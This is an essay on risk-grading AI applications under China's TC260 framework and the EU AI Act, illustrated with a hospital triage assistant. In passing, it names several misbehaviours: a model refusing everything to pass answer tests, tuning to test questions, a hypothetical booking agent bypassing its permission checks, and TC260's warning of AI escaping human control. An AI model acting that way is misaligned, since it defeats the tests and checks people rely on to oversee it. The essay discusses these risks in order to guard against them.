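Suppose a hospital wants an assistant that asks arriving patients about their symptoms and puts them in an urgent, same-day or routine queue. Someone with a heart attack could die in the routine queue, and the hospital expects such an error occasionally, so it assigns grade 4. The hospital's maturity is 4 but the supplier's is 3, so under TC260's rule the two can't go ahead as planned.

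The supplier can try to reach level 4. If it has good procedures but has never measured their results, building a record to measure could take many months. Meanwhile, the hospital could run the assistant silently, comparing its choices with the nurses' without showing them to anyone. That would produce evidence about the assistant without putting patients at risk.

The supplier can also hand over part of the work. TC260 has each organisation assessed for the stages it handles, so a supplier that is weak only at installation could leave that stage to a stronger company. This wouldn't help if the supplier were weak in design. If neither approach works, the hospital has to find another supplier or narrow the use until the grade falls to 3.

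Narrowing the use is legitimate if it removes the danger that justified the higher grade. The hospital can test a proposal by asking whether the assistant could still send a patient having a heart attack to the routine queue.

| Proposed change | Could the error still happen? | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| A nurse examines everyone first, and the assistant only directs non-urgent patients to a department | Only if the nurse has already missed the heart attack | Legitimate |
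| The assistant writes a summary, and a nurse sets the priority | Yes, if the summary omits chest pain and the nurse relies on it | Depends on whether nurses question patients themselves |
| A nurse approves 120 of the assistant's priorities an hour | Yes, because each gets half a minute | Evasion |
| The supplier renames triage "health information" and adds a disclaimer | Yes | Evasion |
| The hospital grades the symptom questions and the queue as separate applications | Yes | Evasion |

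The supplier may narrow the assistant's use purely to save money, which is fine if patients are safer as a result. But the hospital has to make sure the limit holds in practice. If its logs show after three months that 400 of 5,000 patients reached the assistant without seeing a nurse, 8 per cent of patients were outside the use the hospital graded. The hospital could prevent this by having the assistant open only after a nurse has entered the patient's number.

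### Tests, records and ways to stop

Under the general guide, the tests depend on what the application does. If it generates content, testers look for harmful, false or misleading output. If it controls a machine, they check that it avoids unplanned collisions and doesn't shake violently or keep stalling. If it is used for important decisions, they check whether people can understand the reasons and whether a disturbed input changes the result. A tester could describe the same patient to the triage assistant twice, once with "chest pain" and once with "tightness in my chest", and compare the priorities it assigns.

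If the results fall slightly short, the builder adjusts the model and repeats the tests, but if they fall far short, the builder goes back to the design. TC260 doesn't specify the threshold between the two, so the hospital should set one before testing. With a target of 99 per cent, for example, it could require a new design for any result below 97. Otherwise the supplier may keep adjusting a bad system until it happens to pass.

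The organisation must also name one person with primary responsibility for the application's security. It must record important decisions, such as the choice of model, data sources and deployment method, so that investigators can trace responsibility after a serious incident. If the hospital chose a cheaper model that missed more emergencies, the record should show who accepted this and which test results they had seen.

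TC260 wants organisations to plan, before they start building, for a one-click handover to a person, a return to an earlier version and an emergency shutdown. The plan needs to cover staff as well as software. If the assistant sorts 400 patients a day and a nurse can sort 100, the hospital needs four extra nurses on call for when it switches the assistant off.

For uses that could injure people, TC260 also encourages organisations to arrange unconditional relief for victims of serious accidents, because hallucinations and unexplained decisions make fault hard to establish. For example, a patient's family could get help immediately, while the hospital and the supplier were still disputing blame.

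In the draft, only the maturity rule depends directly on the grade, so a grade 1 spelling corrector needs a responsible person and a shutdown plan, just as the triage assistant does. A regulator or hospital that wants to use grades to decide where to put effort has to add its own steps. A hospital might use a table like this one.

| Grade | Testing before launch | Who confirms the grade | Time allowed to stop the system |
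|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | The supplier's own tests | The project manager | One day |
| 3 | Tests on the hospital's own cases | A colleague outside the project | One hour |
| 4 | Independent tests at several hospitals | An outside assessor | Five minutes, with regular drills |
| 5 | Independent tests and a supervised trial | The regulator | At once, with someone always on duty |

The cost of these duties should rise in fairly even steps. If grade 4 cost ten times as much as grade 3, suppliers would argue hard for a 3.

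### What a checkable duty looks like

TC260 has written much more exact duties for generative AI services in GB/T 45654-2025, a standard that took effect on 1 November 2025. CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026) is an English translation. The standard applies mainly to public services that could influence opinion or mobilise people, so it wouldn't automatically cover the triage assistant, but it shows how a regulator can turn a general aim into a test.

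The provider prepares at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk and updates them at least monthly. It prepares another 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. The assessor then draws samples and checks the results against fixed limits.

| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Result needed |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | 96% acceptable |
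| Training data, scanned by software | 10% of each type | 98% acceptable |
| The model's answers, read by people | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| The model's answers, scanned by software | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

Two inspectors who follow these instructions should usually reach the same verdict. The last row prevents an easy form of cheating, since a model that refused everything would pass the other tests of its answers but be useless.

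An exact test can still measure the wrong thing. TC260 requires at least 50 questions on each kind of discrimination and each kind of content it regards as contrary to socialist values, such as incitement to subvert the state. It requires only 20 on grossly inaccurate content, a risk it associates with services such as medical information. A provider with 2,000 questions could therefore include only 20 of this kind, and a random sample of 1,000 would contain about ten. A medical chatbot could get all ten wrong and still score 99 per cent.

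The 90 per cent limit is also imprecise. With 1,000 questions, sampling error is about two percentage points either way, so a model whose true rate is exactly 90 per cent would pass about half the time. Providers may use a bank of test questions to improve the model before testing it again, and the test instructions don't require them to hold any questions back. A good score may therefore partly reflect tuning to the test questions.

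Even so, such duties are far easier to enforce than an instruction to "strengthen assessment", which a company could satisfy by holding an extra meeting. China's ethics guidelines for research on AI in medical imaging, published in August 2026, are similarly vague in places. *从原则倡导到精细指导* (刘, 2026) reports that they require an algorithm's sensitivity and specificity to reach a "suitable" standard. Sensitivity is the share of sick patients the algorithm identifies, and specificity is the share of healthy ones it correctly clears. One developer could consider 80 per cent suitable and another 99. The guidelines also call for repeat tests with different equipment, hospitals and groups of patients. This requirement is easier to check because an inspector can ask for the results.

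Vague wording has a reasonable defence. The right figure depends on the disease, and a number that is demanding today may be too easy in two years. But a regulator can fix the method of testing and let specialists revise the number. For the triage assistant, a checkable duty might read:

- The tester uses at least 630 emergency cases from three hospitals, none of which the supplier has seen.
- The assistant sends no more than two of them to the routine queue.
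- It sends no more than 20 per cent of non-urgent patients to the urgent queue.

Two misses in 630 cases would give 95 per cent confidence that the true miss rate was below about 1 per cent, provided the cases resembled the patients the assistant will see. With no misses, 300 cases would be enough. Limiting how many non-urgent patients the assistant can call urgent stops it from passing by calling everyone urgent.

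European standards bodies are trying to do something similar for security. The draft European standard *prEN 18282* gives objective criteria for deciding whether a safeguard deals adequately with a weakness such as poisoned training data, according to its catalogue entry on iTeh. *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems*, the project page from the German standards body DIN, lists organisations that supply high-risk systems as the standard's main intended users.

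### How a common scale becomes sector rules

A health regulator and a bank regulator can use the same five grades, but each has to decide what a grade requires in its own field. TC260 accordingly divides its guidance into a general guide and guides for particular industries. An organisation in an industry with its own guide must satisfy both.

TC260's June 2026 draft for healthcare gives doctors the final decision. According to Lexis China, doctors must also confirm the AI's outputs, taking into account factors such as a patient's medical history and lifestyle. Patients should be told how far AI is involved in their care, and they may refuse its use. The hospital therefore needs a way to sort patients without the assistant, even when the assistant is working. If one patient in ten refused, nurses would sort 40 of the 400 daily arrivals themselves.

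The duty to confirm outputs shows why a sector rule should take account of grades. Read literally, the duty covers even a suggestion that someone with a rash should go to dermatology. A doctor who had to approve hundreds of these a day would soon stop reading them carefully and might miss an important one. A better rule would require a doctor's confirmation from grade 3 upwards and allow sample checks below that.

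TC260 published a draft for education at the same time as the one for healthcare. 郭 and 冯 argue that schools lack standards and supervision for AI, and that different uses need different risk thresholds and conditions for entry. They list six main settings, including classroom teaching, pupil assessment and school administration. A regulator could put a tool that suggests lesson plans at grade 1 and software that helps decide a pupil's marks at grade 3, then require a teacher to review every mark.

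A low grade can't remove a legal duty. Since 1 March 2026, AI services in China may not push content to minors if it could harm their physical or mental health. That rule would apply to the lesson planner if pupils used it, whatever its grade.

*重磅！六大领域 AI 安全标准即将公开征求意见* (2026), a news digest by 每日新闻摘录 on Sina, reports that TC260's AI working group voted in July on six more sector documents, as a step towards public consultation. The documents cover broadcasting, education, finance, health, emergency management and government. If each group of drafters interprets the grades on its own, grade 4 could come to mean something much milder in a bank than in a hospital. TC260 could prevent this by having all six groups grade the same twenty sample applications and explain any differences.

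### How voluntary standards gain force

A company can legally ignore a recommended standard, but it may then struggle to get its product approved or sold. TC260 designed GB/T 45654 partly to support official filing. Providers of generative AI services that could sway public opinion must file with the CAC. China Briefing counts more than 700 registered models by the end of 2025. A provider that hasn't run the standard tests would have to convince officials of its model's safety in some other way.

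Inspectors can use a standard in the same way after an incident. A hospital that followed the general guide can show inspectors its grade, its test results and the name of the responsible person. Without such records, the hospital has to reconstruct its reasoning from memory, when everyone involved has a motive to remember it favourably.

Regulators can also issue guidance directly to the organisations they supervise. In June 2026 China's financial regulator published 32 measures on AI for banks and insurers, covering governance, data, risk management, supervision and other subjects (reposted by the legal scholar Larry Catá Backer in *国家金融监督管理总局发布*, 2026). Banks are unlikely to treat such guidance as optional, because the regulator that issues it also inspects them.

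Buyers can also write a standard into their tenders, but their requirements may differ. The guidelines that the CAC and China's planning agency issued for government use of large models don't specify how agencies should choose a model, according to CSET's *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2026). A supplier could therefore face different pass rates in different cities. Regulators could reduce the effort wasted on meeting different requirements by publishing template tender clauses.

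Some duties will become compulsory. The Sina digest reports that TC260 is also preparing a mandatory national standard on basic security for AI agents. If the triage assistant could book tests or change appointments by itself, the hospital might have to comply with that standard whatever its tenders required.

A voluntary standard gains only limited force in these ways. CSET doubts that regulators can enforce the stricter parts of GB/T 45654, given how fiercely Chinese AI companies compete and how quickly they change their models.

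### Who checks the grade

A hospital that assigns its own grade has a reason to choose a low one, because more suppliers will then qualify. The supplier has the same interest. TC260 offers the general guide to regulators and outside testers as a reference, but doesn't require anyone to confirm the grade.

China's older protection scheme for information systems has stronger checks. The operator proposes a level, experts review the proposal if the level is 2 or higher, and the police examine it when the operator registers the system. An accredited laboratory tests level 3 systems every year. Similar checks for AI could begin at grade 3, which would spare the many harmless applications, but they should also cover a sample of systems at grades 1 and 2. Otherwise, an organisation could avoid all checks by grading its system below 3.

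宋 reports that the four-grade industry standard on AI risk management also requires a model audit, in which someone independently verifies how a system runs and what results it produces. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers* calls for an independent audit of an application's controls at least every 12 months. It also advises auditors to check whether existing certificates covered AI risks. For example, a supplier's certificate may cover its data centre but not whether its assistant recognises a heart attack.

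The hospital should also audit further up the supply chain. The alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers* recommends that a customer's audit plans reflect the risk of each use and include the companies that supply the underlying models. If the triage supplier built its assistant on another company's model, auditing only the supplier would miss part of the system.

The assessor needs to be independent as well as competent. Xinhua's website led the work on the five-level scheme for AI assistants and plans to help set up its evaluations. The scheme's drafters also recommend using trusted knowledge sources and give Xinhua's own as an example. The developer of an assistant that uses a rival's news archive might reasonably want a different assessor. For technical help, a hospital could look for a firm with the AI security qualification described in the China Information Technology Security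 Evaluation Center's *信息安全服务资质申请与维持指南* (2026). The centre is a state testing body, and its qualification levels for firms that sell security services are separate from TC260's maturity levels.

Checks also have to be frequent enough to deter cheating. Suppose a false grade 3 saves a hospital group 500,000 yuan and inspectors examine one application in fifty. A group that cared only about money would cheat unless it expected a penalty above 25 million yuan. If inspectors examined one in five, a penalty above 2.5 million would be enough. Inspectors can also catch more cheating by targeting suspicious applications. If most hospitals put triage assistants at grade 4 but all of one supplier's customers report grade 3, inspectors should start with that supplier.

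### Compliance costs and small firms

There is little public evidence on what China's duties cost. China Briefing reports that intermediaries charge 15,000 to 80,000 yuan (about $2,000 to $11,000) to handle one generative AI filing. The top price is 4 per cent of annual revenue for a company that takes in 2 million yuan and 0.004 per cent for one that takes in 2 billion.

The fee doesn't include the cost of making the product safer, and may not include all the testing. Under GB/T 45654, people have to read at least 1,600 of the model's answers, which would take 53 hours at two minutes each. Reading 4,000 items of training text at one minute each would take another 67 hours. Together, this is about three weeks' work for one person, not counting time spent fixing faults or updating the questions. Specialist testing probably costs much more per hour, since the China Academy of Information and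 Communications Technology considers AI security harder to test than ordinary network or data security.

European estimates show more clearly why small firms worry. In its 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act, the European Commission estimated that the high-risk requirements would add €6,000 to €7,000 to the cost of an average system worth €170,000. Verification would add €3,000 to €7,500, bringing the total to between 5 and 9 per cent of the system's value. But a supporting study put the cost of setting up a quality management system from scratch at €193,000 to €330,000. A firm with fifty products could spread this to a few thousand euros each, while a firm with one average product would spend more than the product was worth. These forecasts predate the final Act, so actual costs may differ.

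Uniform duties would avoid the expense of grading and the arguments about it. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* describes a standard of this type, EN 304 223, which sets minimum measures against threats such as poisoned data and instructions hidden in documents. A method for checking compliance was still in development when techUK wrote. A good security argument for such a minimum is that an intruder who gets into a neglected grade 1 tool may be able to reach the rest of the hospital's network.

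The argument works for cheap measures, such as access controls, software updates and a named contact, but not for independent trials at several hospitals, which would force many harmless tools off the market without making anyone much safer. It makes sense to require the cheap measures of everyone and reserve the expensive ones for the upper grades.

Small firms should get help meeting their duties rather than an exemption just for being small. A ten-person company whose triage assistant runs in 500 hospitals can do more harm than a large company whose assistant runs in one. Jiangsu Provincial Government's *Jiangsu Formulates New Guidelines for AI Application Security in the Manufacturing Sector* (2026) describes advice that accounts for the different needs of large and small manufacturers. TC260's May 2026 ethics guide is also meant to help smaller firms and creates no new rules, according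 to SESEC's *SAC/TC260(Cybersecurity) Publishes Reference AI Ethics-Safety Guidelines*. In Framework 3.0, TC260 supports regulatory sandboxes, supervised trials that leave room for mistakes.

Sharing test results would probably save more than any of these. If an independent test of the triage assistant cost 300,000 yuan and thirty hospitals each commissioned one, they would spend 9 million yuan. If they shared one test, each would pay 10,000 yuan. Each hospital would still have to test whatever depends on its own patients and staff, such as whether the assistant understands the local dialect and whether nurses notice its mistakes.

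## Keeping grades up to date

A grade describes an application on the day of the assessment. If the supplier gives the triage assistant a new language model six months later, the hospital's test results describe software that patients no longer use. The thresholds between grades and the list of risks also go out of date, usually more slowly, and different people have to update them.

| What goes out of date | A typical cause | Who can change it | Time needed |
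|---|---|---|---|
| The grade of one application | A new model, new powers or many more users | The organisation that runs it | Days or weeks |
| The thresholds between grades | Cheaper training or better test methods | TC260, the European Commission, or the company that wrote them | Days for a company, months or years for a regulator |
| The list of risks | A new kind of system, such as agents | The same bodies, or legislators if the list is part of a law | A month to more than a year |

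It helps to know whether the test results or the list of dangers is out of date, because repeating a test won't fix an old list. A hospital that re-tests an AI agent every month against a list written for chatbots will get up-to-date results but still miss the agent's main dangers.

### TC260's rule for re-testing

In its general guide of January 2026, TC260 tells organisations to repeat their security tests every year and whenever routine monitoring shows a small change in risk, and then to adjust their safeguards. If a new kind of risk has appeared, TC260 tells them to update their security requirements too.

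After a major incident, or a marked change in the setting, the system's intelligence or the scale of its use, the organisation repeats the tests to check whether its safeguards still work. If they don't, it returns to the planning stage, where it redesigns them and grades the application again.

If an organisation regrades an application only when it fails a test, the grade can become too low without anyone noticing. When fifty hospitals adopt software that only one used before, a rare fatal error becomes about fifty times as common. But the software hasn't changed, so it passes the same tests and nobody has to reconsider its grade. A careful organisation would regrade after every significant change, including a change in how widely the software is used, whatever the test results.

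TC260 also gives no figures for "small" or "marked". Without them, people will tend to call a change marked only after somebody has complained about it.

### Triggers for the triage assistant

The hospital can settle the question by writing its own re-grading triggers before the assistant goes live. For an assistant that sorts 400 patients a day, the triggers might look like this.

| What changes | Repeat the tests | Repeat the tests and grade again |
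|---|---|---|
| Setting | A second entrance at the same hospital | Use with children, or by patients at home |
| Model | New wording in the assistant's instructions | Any new base model, or further training |
| Tools | Access to one more kind of patient record | Power to book, cancel or order anything |
| Human control | Nurses review fewer of its choices | Nurses stop reviewing its choices |
| Scale | At least twice as many patients | At least ten times as many patients |
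| Results | 10 or 11 missed emergencies in a month | 12 or more |

The figures in the last row assume that 20 of the 400 daily patients are emergencies, so the assistant sees about 600 emergencies a month. At a miss rate of 1 per cent, it would send six of them to the routine queue in a typical month. Chance alone would raise that number to 12 or more in about 2 per cent of months, causing a false alarm roughly once every four years. If the true miss rate rose to 3 per cent, the count would reach 12 in about 95 per cent of months. The alarm only works if someone checks what later happened to patients in the routine queue, so that the hospital learns about the assistant's misses.

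The hospital should measure each change since the last grading, not since the previous month. Nobody is alarmed when the number of patients grows by half, but after six such increases it is more than eleven times the original.

Only the supplier knows when it changes the base model, so the contract should name the model version and require notice, perhaps 30 days, so that the hospital can test a new version before it is used with any patient. This applies to every new model, because a newer one isn't always more capable. On the Epoch AI Capabilities Index, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scores 158.7. GPT-5.5 Instant, which came out twelve days later, scores 143.6, so a supplier that switched to it for speed would lose about a year of progress in capability.

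Strict triggers can also create more work than staff can handle. OpenAI released five versions, from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6, in the seven months to July 2026. If the supplier adopted each one, the hospital would have to grade the assistant five times. The hospital could instead accept a new model twice a year, except for urgent security fixes.

Planned changes need less review than unplanned ones. Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects compliance or the system's purpose. A provider can therefore describe some changes in the first assessment, such as retraining within fixed accuracy limits, and avoid a new assessment each time. The hospital could do the same with routine updates to the assistant's list of clinics.

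Developers of general-purpose models need other triggers, because they have to act before there is an application. In METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from a non-profit that evaluates AI models, a developer runs light tests at each doubling of effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods). The developer also tests after each stage of later training, and before giving the model new tools or giving more teams access to it. The most capable model on sale gets a full assessment at least every six months, unless it hasn't changed, is about as safe as a model already assessed, or will have a stronger successor within a month. METR wrote the template for an imaginary developer and doesn't present it as ideal.

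Doublings of training compute are easy to count, but they get further apart as training goes on. In a 90-day run that uses compute at a steady rate, the last three fall on about days 22, 45 and 90. The longest gap between tests is therefore the second half of the run, when the model is most capable. A developer could shorten it by also setting a maximum time between tests, such as two weeks.

### What a late review costs

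Suppose a new base model raises the share of emergencies that the triage assistant misses from 1 to 3 per cent, and nobody notices. With 20 emergencies a day, that adds 0.4 missed patients a day. If the change is equally likely to come at any time, a hospital that reviews the assistant every *T* days will wait *T*/2 days on average before it looks. If the tests and the decision then take *d* days:

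Extra missed emergencies = 0.4 × (*T*/2 + *d*)

The table assumes that *d* is 30 days and that the hospital leaves the assistant running in the meantime.

| When the hospital reviews the assistant | Average wait | Extra missed emergencies |
|---|---|---|
| Every year | 182 days | 85 |
| Every quarter | 46 days | 30 |
| Every month | 15 days | 18 |
| On the day of the change | None | 12 |
| Before the change goes live | None | 0 |

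Going from yearly to quarterly reviews adds three reviews a year and spares 55 patients. Going from quarterly to monthly adds another eight reviews but spares only 12 more patients. By then the hospital would do better to speed up the tests, since cutting them from 30 days to 10 spares eight patients without adding any reviews. Advance notice from the supplier is more effective than all of these measures, but it doesn't help with changes that nobody announces, such as a new group of patients or nurses who have stopped paying attention.

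### How fast the models improve

The general pace of AI progress affects how quickly grades go stale. A model used in a hospital doesn't become more capable on its own, but suppliers replace models and attackers get better ones.

The best score on Epoch AI's index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. Among non-reasoning models, the rate was 6 points a year. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI found that the pace increased in April 2024, from about 8 points a year to about 15. The two analyses divide the data differently, but the pace roughly doubled in both.

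At a rate of 14 points a year, the best models gain an average of 7 points on a grade that is reviewed yearly, because the grade is on average six months old. Just before the next review, the gap is 14 points. With quarterly reviews, the average gap is 1.75 points and the maximum is 3.5.

Those figures may already be too low. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 held the record in June 2026 with 162.5 points. Its successor, Claude Fable 5.2, reached 174 in November, the current frontier on Globaia's chart of Epoch's data. The gain of 11.5 points in five months is equivalent to about 28 a year, a rate that would double every gap in the previous paragraph. Two record-holders are too few to establish a trend, and the scores are uncertain. Epoch's 90 per cent interval for Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8. If the newer score is about as uncertain and the errors are independent, the true gain was probably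 between 7 and 16 points, and even 7 points in five months is faster than 14 a year.

Capability scores don't convert directly into risk. Epoch set the scale by giving one model from 2024 a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150, so 7 points is about a third of the gap between those two models. The scale doesn't measure harms such as missed heart attacks, and a model can gain points in mathematics without getting better at hacking. More capability can even make an application safer. A better model would probably miss fewer emergencies, although one with access to the booking system might also find more ways to do something nobody wanted.

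The index is also too imprecise to measure changes over short intervals. Its uncertainty of 3 points either way is larger than the 1.75-point gap between an average quarterly grade and the frontier. The figures can help an organisation decide how often to review its grades, but it has to test its own application to learn what has changed.

### How China revises its lists and thresholds

TC260 has reissued its framework every September since 2024. Three days after the first version came out, OpenAI released o1-mini, one of its first reasoning models. TC260 took account of such models a year later, in Framework 2.0. According to Jiang, TC260 attributes the update in its preface to advances "beyond expectation", including strong reasoning models and small, efficient open-weight models. By then, the record on Epoch's index had risen by 13 points.

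A year is quick for a national document. TC260 can keep to that pace partly because the framework is not binding, so updates don't need a parliamentary vote and mistakes can be left until the next edition.

TC260 can issue practice guides faster. LexisNexis' *TC260 Seeks Comments on Ethical Security Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Applications 1.0* (2026) dates a draft ethics guide to 17 April 2026, with comments due by 26 April. SESEC reports that TC260 published the final guide on 19 May. But a nine-day comment period gives a hospital or a small firm very little time to read a draft, consult its engineers and reply.

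Some guides take longer, even when their advice is simple. Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee opened consultation on Cybersecurity Standard Practice Guide* (2026) records a two-week consultation in January 2026 on safety advice for users of AI services. USITO's *TC260 Released Cybersecurity Standard Practice Guideline* reports the release of what appears to be the finished version on 24 August, seven months later. The guide mostly advises people to use legitimate services and to distrust some of the answers.

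The criteria for the five grades will probably be the slowest part to change, because they belong in a national standard. The first draft alone took almost ten months. If a threshold turns out to be wrong, the fastest remedy would be a practice guide on how to interpret it.

### What the European Commission can change alone

The EU put its main thresholds into a law, then gave the Commission power to amend some of them by delegated act, a legal measure that the Commission adopts by itself within limits set by the legislators. Parliament and the member states' governments, meeting in the Council, then have three months to object, and either can add three more. If neither objects, the change takes effect.

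The Commission can use this power to change the compute threshold for general-purpose models when better algorithms or hardware make it obsolete. Whether to raise or lower it is debatable. If training methods became three times as efficient each year, a developer could match a 10²⁵-operation model two years later with about a ninth of the computation, which is a reason to lower the threshold. A reason to raise it is that the Act is aimed at the most advanced models, and as these grow, a fixed threshold captures more and more models that are nowhere near the frontier.

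The Commission can also add uses to the high-risk list in Annex III, but only within the areas the list already covers and only if the risk is at least comparable to that of uses already listed. For example, it could add a new kind of recruitment software. Companion chatbots fit none of the areas, so adding them would probably take a new law.

Banning a practice always takes a new law. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, banned AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent or material showing child sexual abuse. The process began with the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), dated 19 November 2025. The final text is dated 8 July 2026, less than eight months later, which is fast for an EU law. The bans have applied since 2 December 2026.

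Delegated powers can loosen rules as well as tighten them. The European Union used the same regulation to let the Commission limit some of the Act's duties for products whose own safety laws already give equal protection.

A change in the law can also alter a system's grade when the system itself hasn't changed. The Digital Omnibus on AI narrowed the AI Act's definition of a safety component, which decides whether AI inside many products counts as high-risk. The definition now excludes software meant only for convenience, efficiency or better performance. Software that shortens waiting times for a lift would therefore not count as a safety component, but software that keeps the doors from closing on someone would. An assessor can look for such changes in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the Act with additions in green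 and deletions in red.

### When companies revise their own thresholds

A company can add a risk to its framework or remove one within a week. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the dangerous abilities it tracks under its Preparedness Framework and left the problem to its usage rules. Five months later Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation, which is much the same danger. The two companies disagreed about what such a framework is for, and nothing suggests that one knew something the other didn't.

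When a company relaxes a requirement days before it has to meet it, outsiders can't easily tell whether the change was sensible or just convenient. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the security standard for its more dangerous models, so that it no longer covered theft by employees with access to the systems that process a model's parameters. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model under that standard. The change may have been reasonable, because trusted insiders are extremely hard to stop.

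In October 2024, Anthropic also doubled the maximum interval between full assessments from three months to six, to avoid rushed tests. At 14 points a year, the best models can gain 7 points between full assessments instead of 3.5. Two thorough tests a year may still reveal more than four rushed ones, especially if Anthropic runs lighter tests in between.

The larger revision was to the consequences of reaching a tier. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, committed it to pause training if its models' abilities exceeded what its safeguards could handle. In its 2026 policy, the strictest standard is a recommendation to the whole industry. OpenAI, by contrast, tightened its security requirements for Astra in August 2026, in the middle of development.

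To prevent the worst abuses, a rule could let companies tighten a threshold at any time but apply a looser one only to models they have not yet begun training. METR's template adds a public record of changes and a review of the framework at least once a year.

### Why the EU's high-risk duties moved

The duties for the uses in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, were due to start on 2 August 2026 and will now start on 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, including the hospital's scan reader, the date moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. According to the National Law Review, the amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of the old deadlines. Careful companies had by then spent months preparing to meet that deadline.

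The main reason was that the standards weren't ready. A company that follows the official European standards can presume that it complies with the Act. Without them, it has to work out for itself what a phrase like "appropriate accuracy" means. In May 2023, the Commission asked for the standards by April 2025. European Parliament Research reports that the standards bodies missed that date and then a second one in August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the rest are still in development. Many countries were also late setting up their authorities and the bodies that check products.

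The Commission had proposed that the rules start to apply some months after it confirmed that the standards were ready, and no later than the present dates. Parliament and the Council preferred fixed dates. Fixed dates help companies plan, but in late 2027 the EU could again reach the start date before the standards are ready.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and argues that the EU has only gained time. Raposo thinks the Act requires too much of high-risk systems and that a later start doesn't fix this. The objection is fair with regard to the duties, most of which will be the same at the new date. But if the standards are finished by then, the delay will have solved the problem that made the old date unworkable. The National Law Review warns companies not to treat the delay as a general pause.

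### Stable rules and fast revision

Frequent revision takes a lot of staff time and leads companies to put off preparing for rules that may soon change. If re-grading takes 40 hours per application, a hospital with 30 applications would need 1,200 hours after each new framework. It can save most of those hours by re-grading only the applications that a revision affects. When TC260 added its appendix on agents, for example, the hospital could have kept the grade of its scan reader, which is not an agent.

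The case for updating grades quickly is that a technology can become harder to control while regulators wait. 姚 and colleagues (2026) argue in *全球人工智能治理趋势*, a Fudan University report on global AI governance, that rules lag behind technology and that controlling a technology may be too expensive or impossible once people depend on it. Regulators who act early may therefore target the wrong danger, but if they wait for proof, hospitals may already rely on the system. 姚 and colleagues recommend fixed red lines for the gravest risks, such as loss of control over highly autonomous systems or attacks on power grids, and flexible rules in less sensitive fields.

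The division makes sense, but most grading work falls between those extremes. One proposal for that work is to set duties in law and put the measures in annexes that a regulator can amend. For example, the law could require suppliers of triage software to show that it rarely sends an emergency to the routine queue, using cases the suppliers have never seen. The annex would set the test at 630 cases with no more than two misses. If the software improved, the regulator could allow fewer misses without asking a parliament to amend the law.

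A regulator under pressure from suppliers could use the annex to make the duty meaningless, by allowing twenty misses, say, without any change to the text of the law. Legislators can guard against this by setting a minimum in the law itself and by making measures harder to loosen than to tighten, for instance by requiring six months' notice and published reasons before a measure is loosened. Obsolete tests would then pile up, because adding a test would always be easier than removing one. Each measure should therefore expire after perhaps three years unless the regulator renews it.

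The European delay arose because the EU wrote the duties and their starting date into law but left much of the technical detail to standards bodies, which didn't finish in time. A safer law would start each duty a fixed period, such as twelve months, after the regulator publishes the measures for meeting it. It would also need simple interim measures that apply if the regulator is late, because otherwise a slow regulator could postpone the duty indefinitely.

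## Handling sudden risks

Reviews and re-grading triggers depend on someone having time to test a change before it causes harm, and sometimes no one does. A model may gain a dangerous ability between tests, a researcher may discover a years-old weakness in a system, or an incident may do most of its damage before the people in charge can meet. China's national emergency plan, *国家突发事件总体应急预案* (2025), defines a sudden incident as one that causes or may cause serious harm to society and needs an emergency response. It groups cyber and data incidents with mining and nuclear accidents.

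### Why past frequency misleads

Assessors usually estimate likelihood from past events. This works for an AI system that reads scans and misses a steady share of tumours, but not for sudden risks.

When an AI system gains a new ability, its earlier safety record reflects a less capable model. For example, a hospital's booking agent may have gone two years without bypassing its permission checks because its model couldn't. If the supplier installs a model that can, those two years are no longer evidence that the agent is safe.

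A hidden weakness produces no incidents until someone finds it. Suppose an encryption method has survived thirty years of attacks. That record offers little reassurance, because attackers get better and the chance of a break doesn't stay the same from year to year. The method can go from having no known attacks to having a practical one in the week somebody finds the right mathematics.

In a fast incident, an assessor may estimate the frequency correctly but misjudge the severity. Suppose the booking agent starts to cancel 30 appointments a minute. If staff take 20 minutes to notice and another 10 to find someone allowed to switch it off, it will cancel 900. An assessor who imagined a confused clerk cancelling 30 an hour would have expected 15.

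翁春露, a researcher at China's Central Party School, proposes designing for an AI equivalent of the Chernobyl disaster. In *从二阶防控到四阶规避* (2025), 翁 recommends safety thresholds, planning for the worst case, and redundancy that lets a system survive a fault. But a sufficiently frightening worst case can justify any expense. A hospital, for example, can limit its spending by using the worst case to design emergency stops and past frequency to plan for ordinary errors.

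### Emergency stops in Framework 2.0

TC260 warned in Framework 2.0 that AI might make a sudden, unexpected leap in intelligence and escape human control. According to China Daily, Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory said on the CAC's website that the aim had moved from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control.

TC260's main remedy is a control system at critical stages so that "humans retain the final decision-making authority" (Carnegie Endowment translation, 2025). For "extreme situations" it adds "circuit breakers and one-click control". A circuit breaker stops the system automatically when a measurement passes a limit, while one-click control lets a person stop it. TC260 doesn't define how large a leap would justify using either.

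Final authority is only useful if the person who holds it has enough information and time to disagree. A doctor can judge one unusual medication order, but nobody can judge 30 cancellations a minute. For fast actions, people have to set limits in advance.

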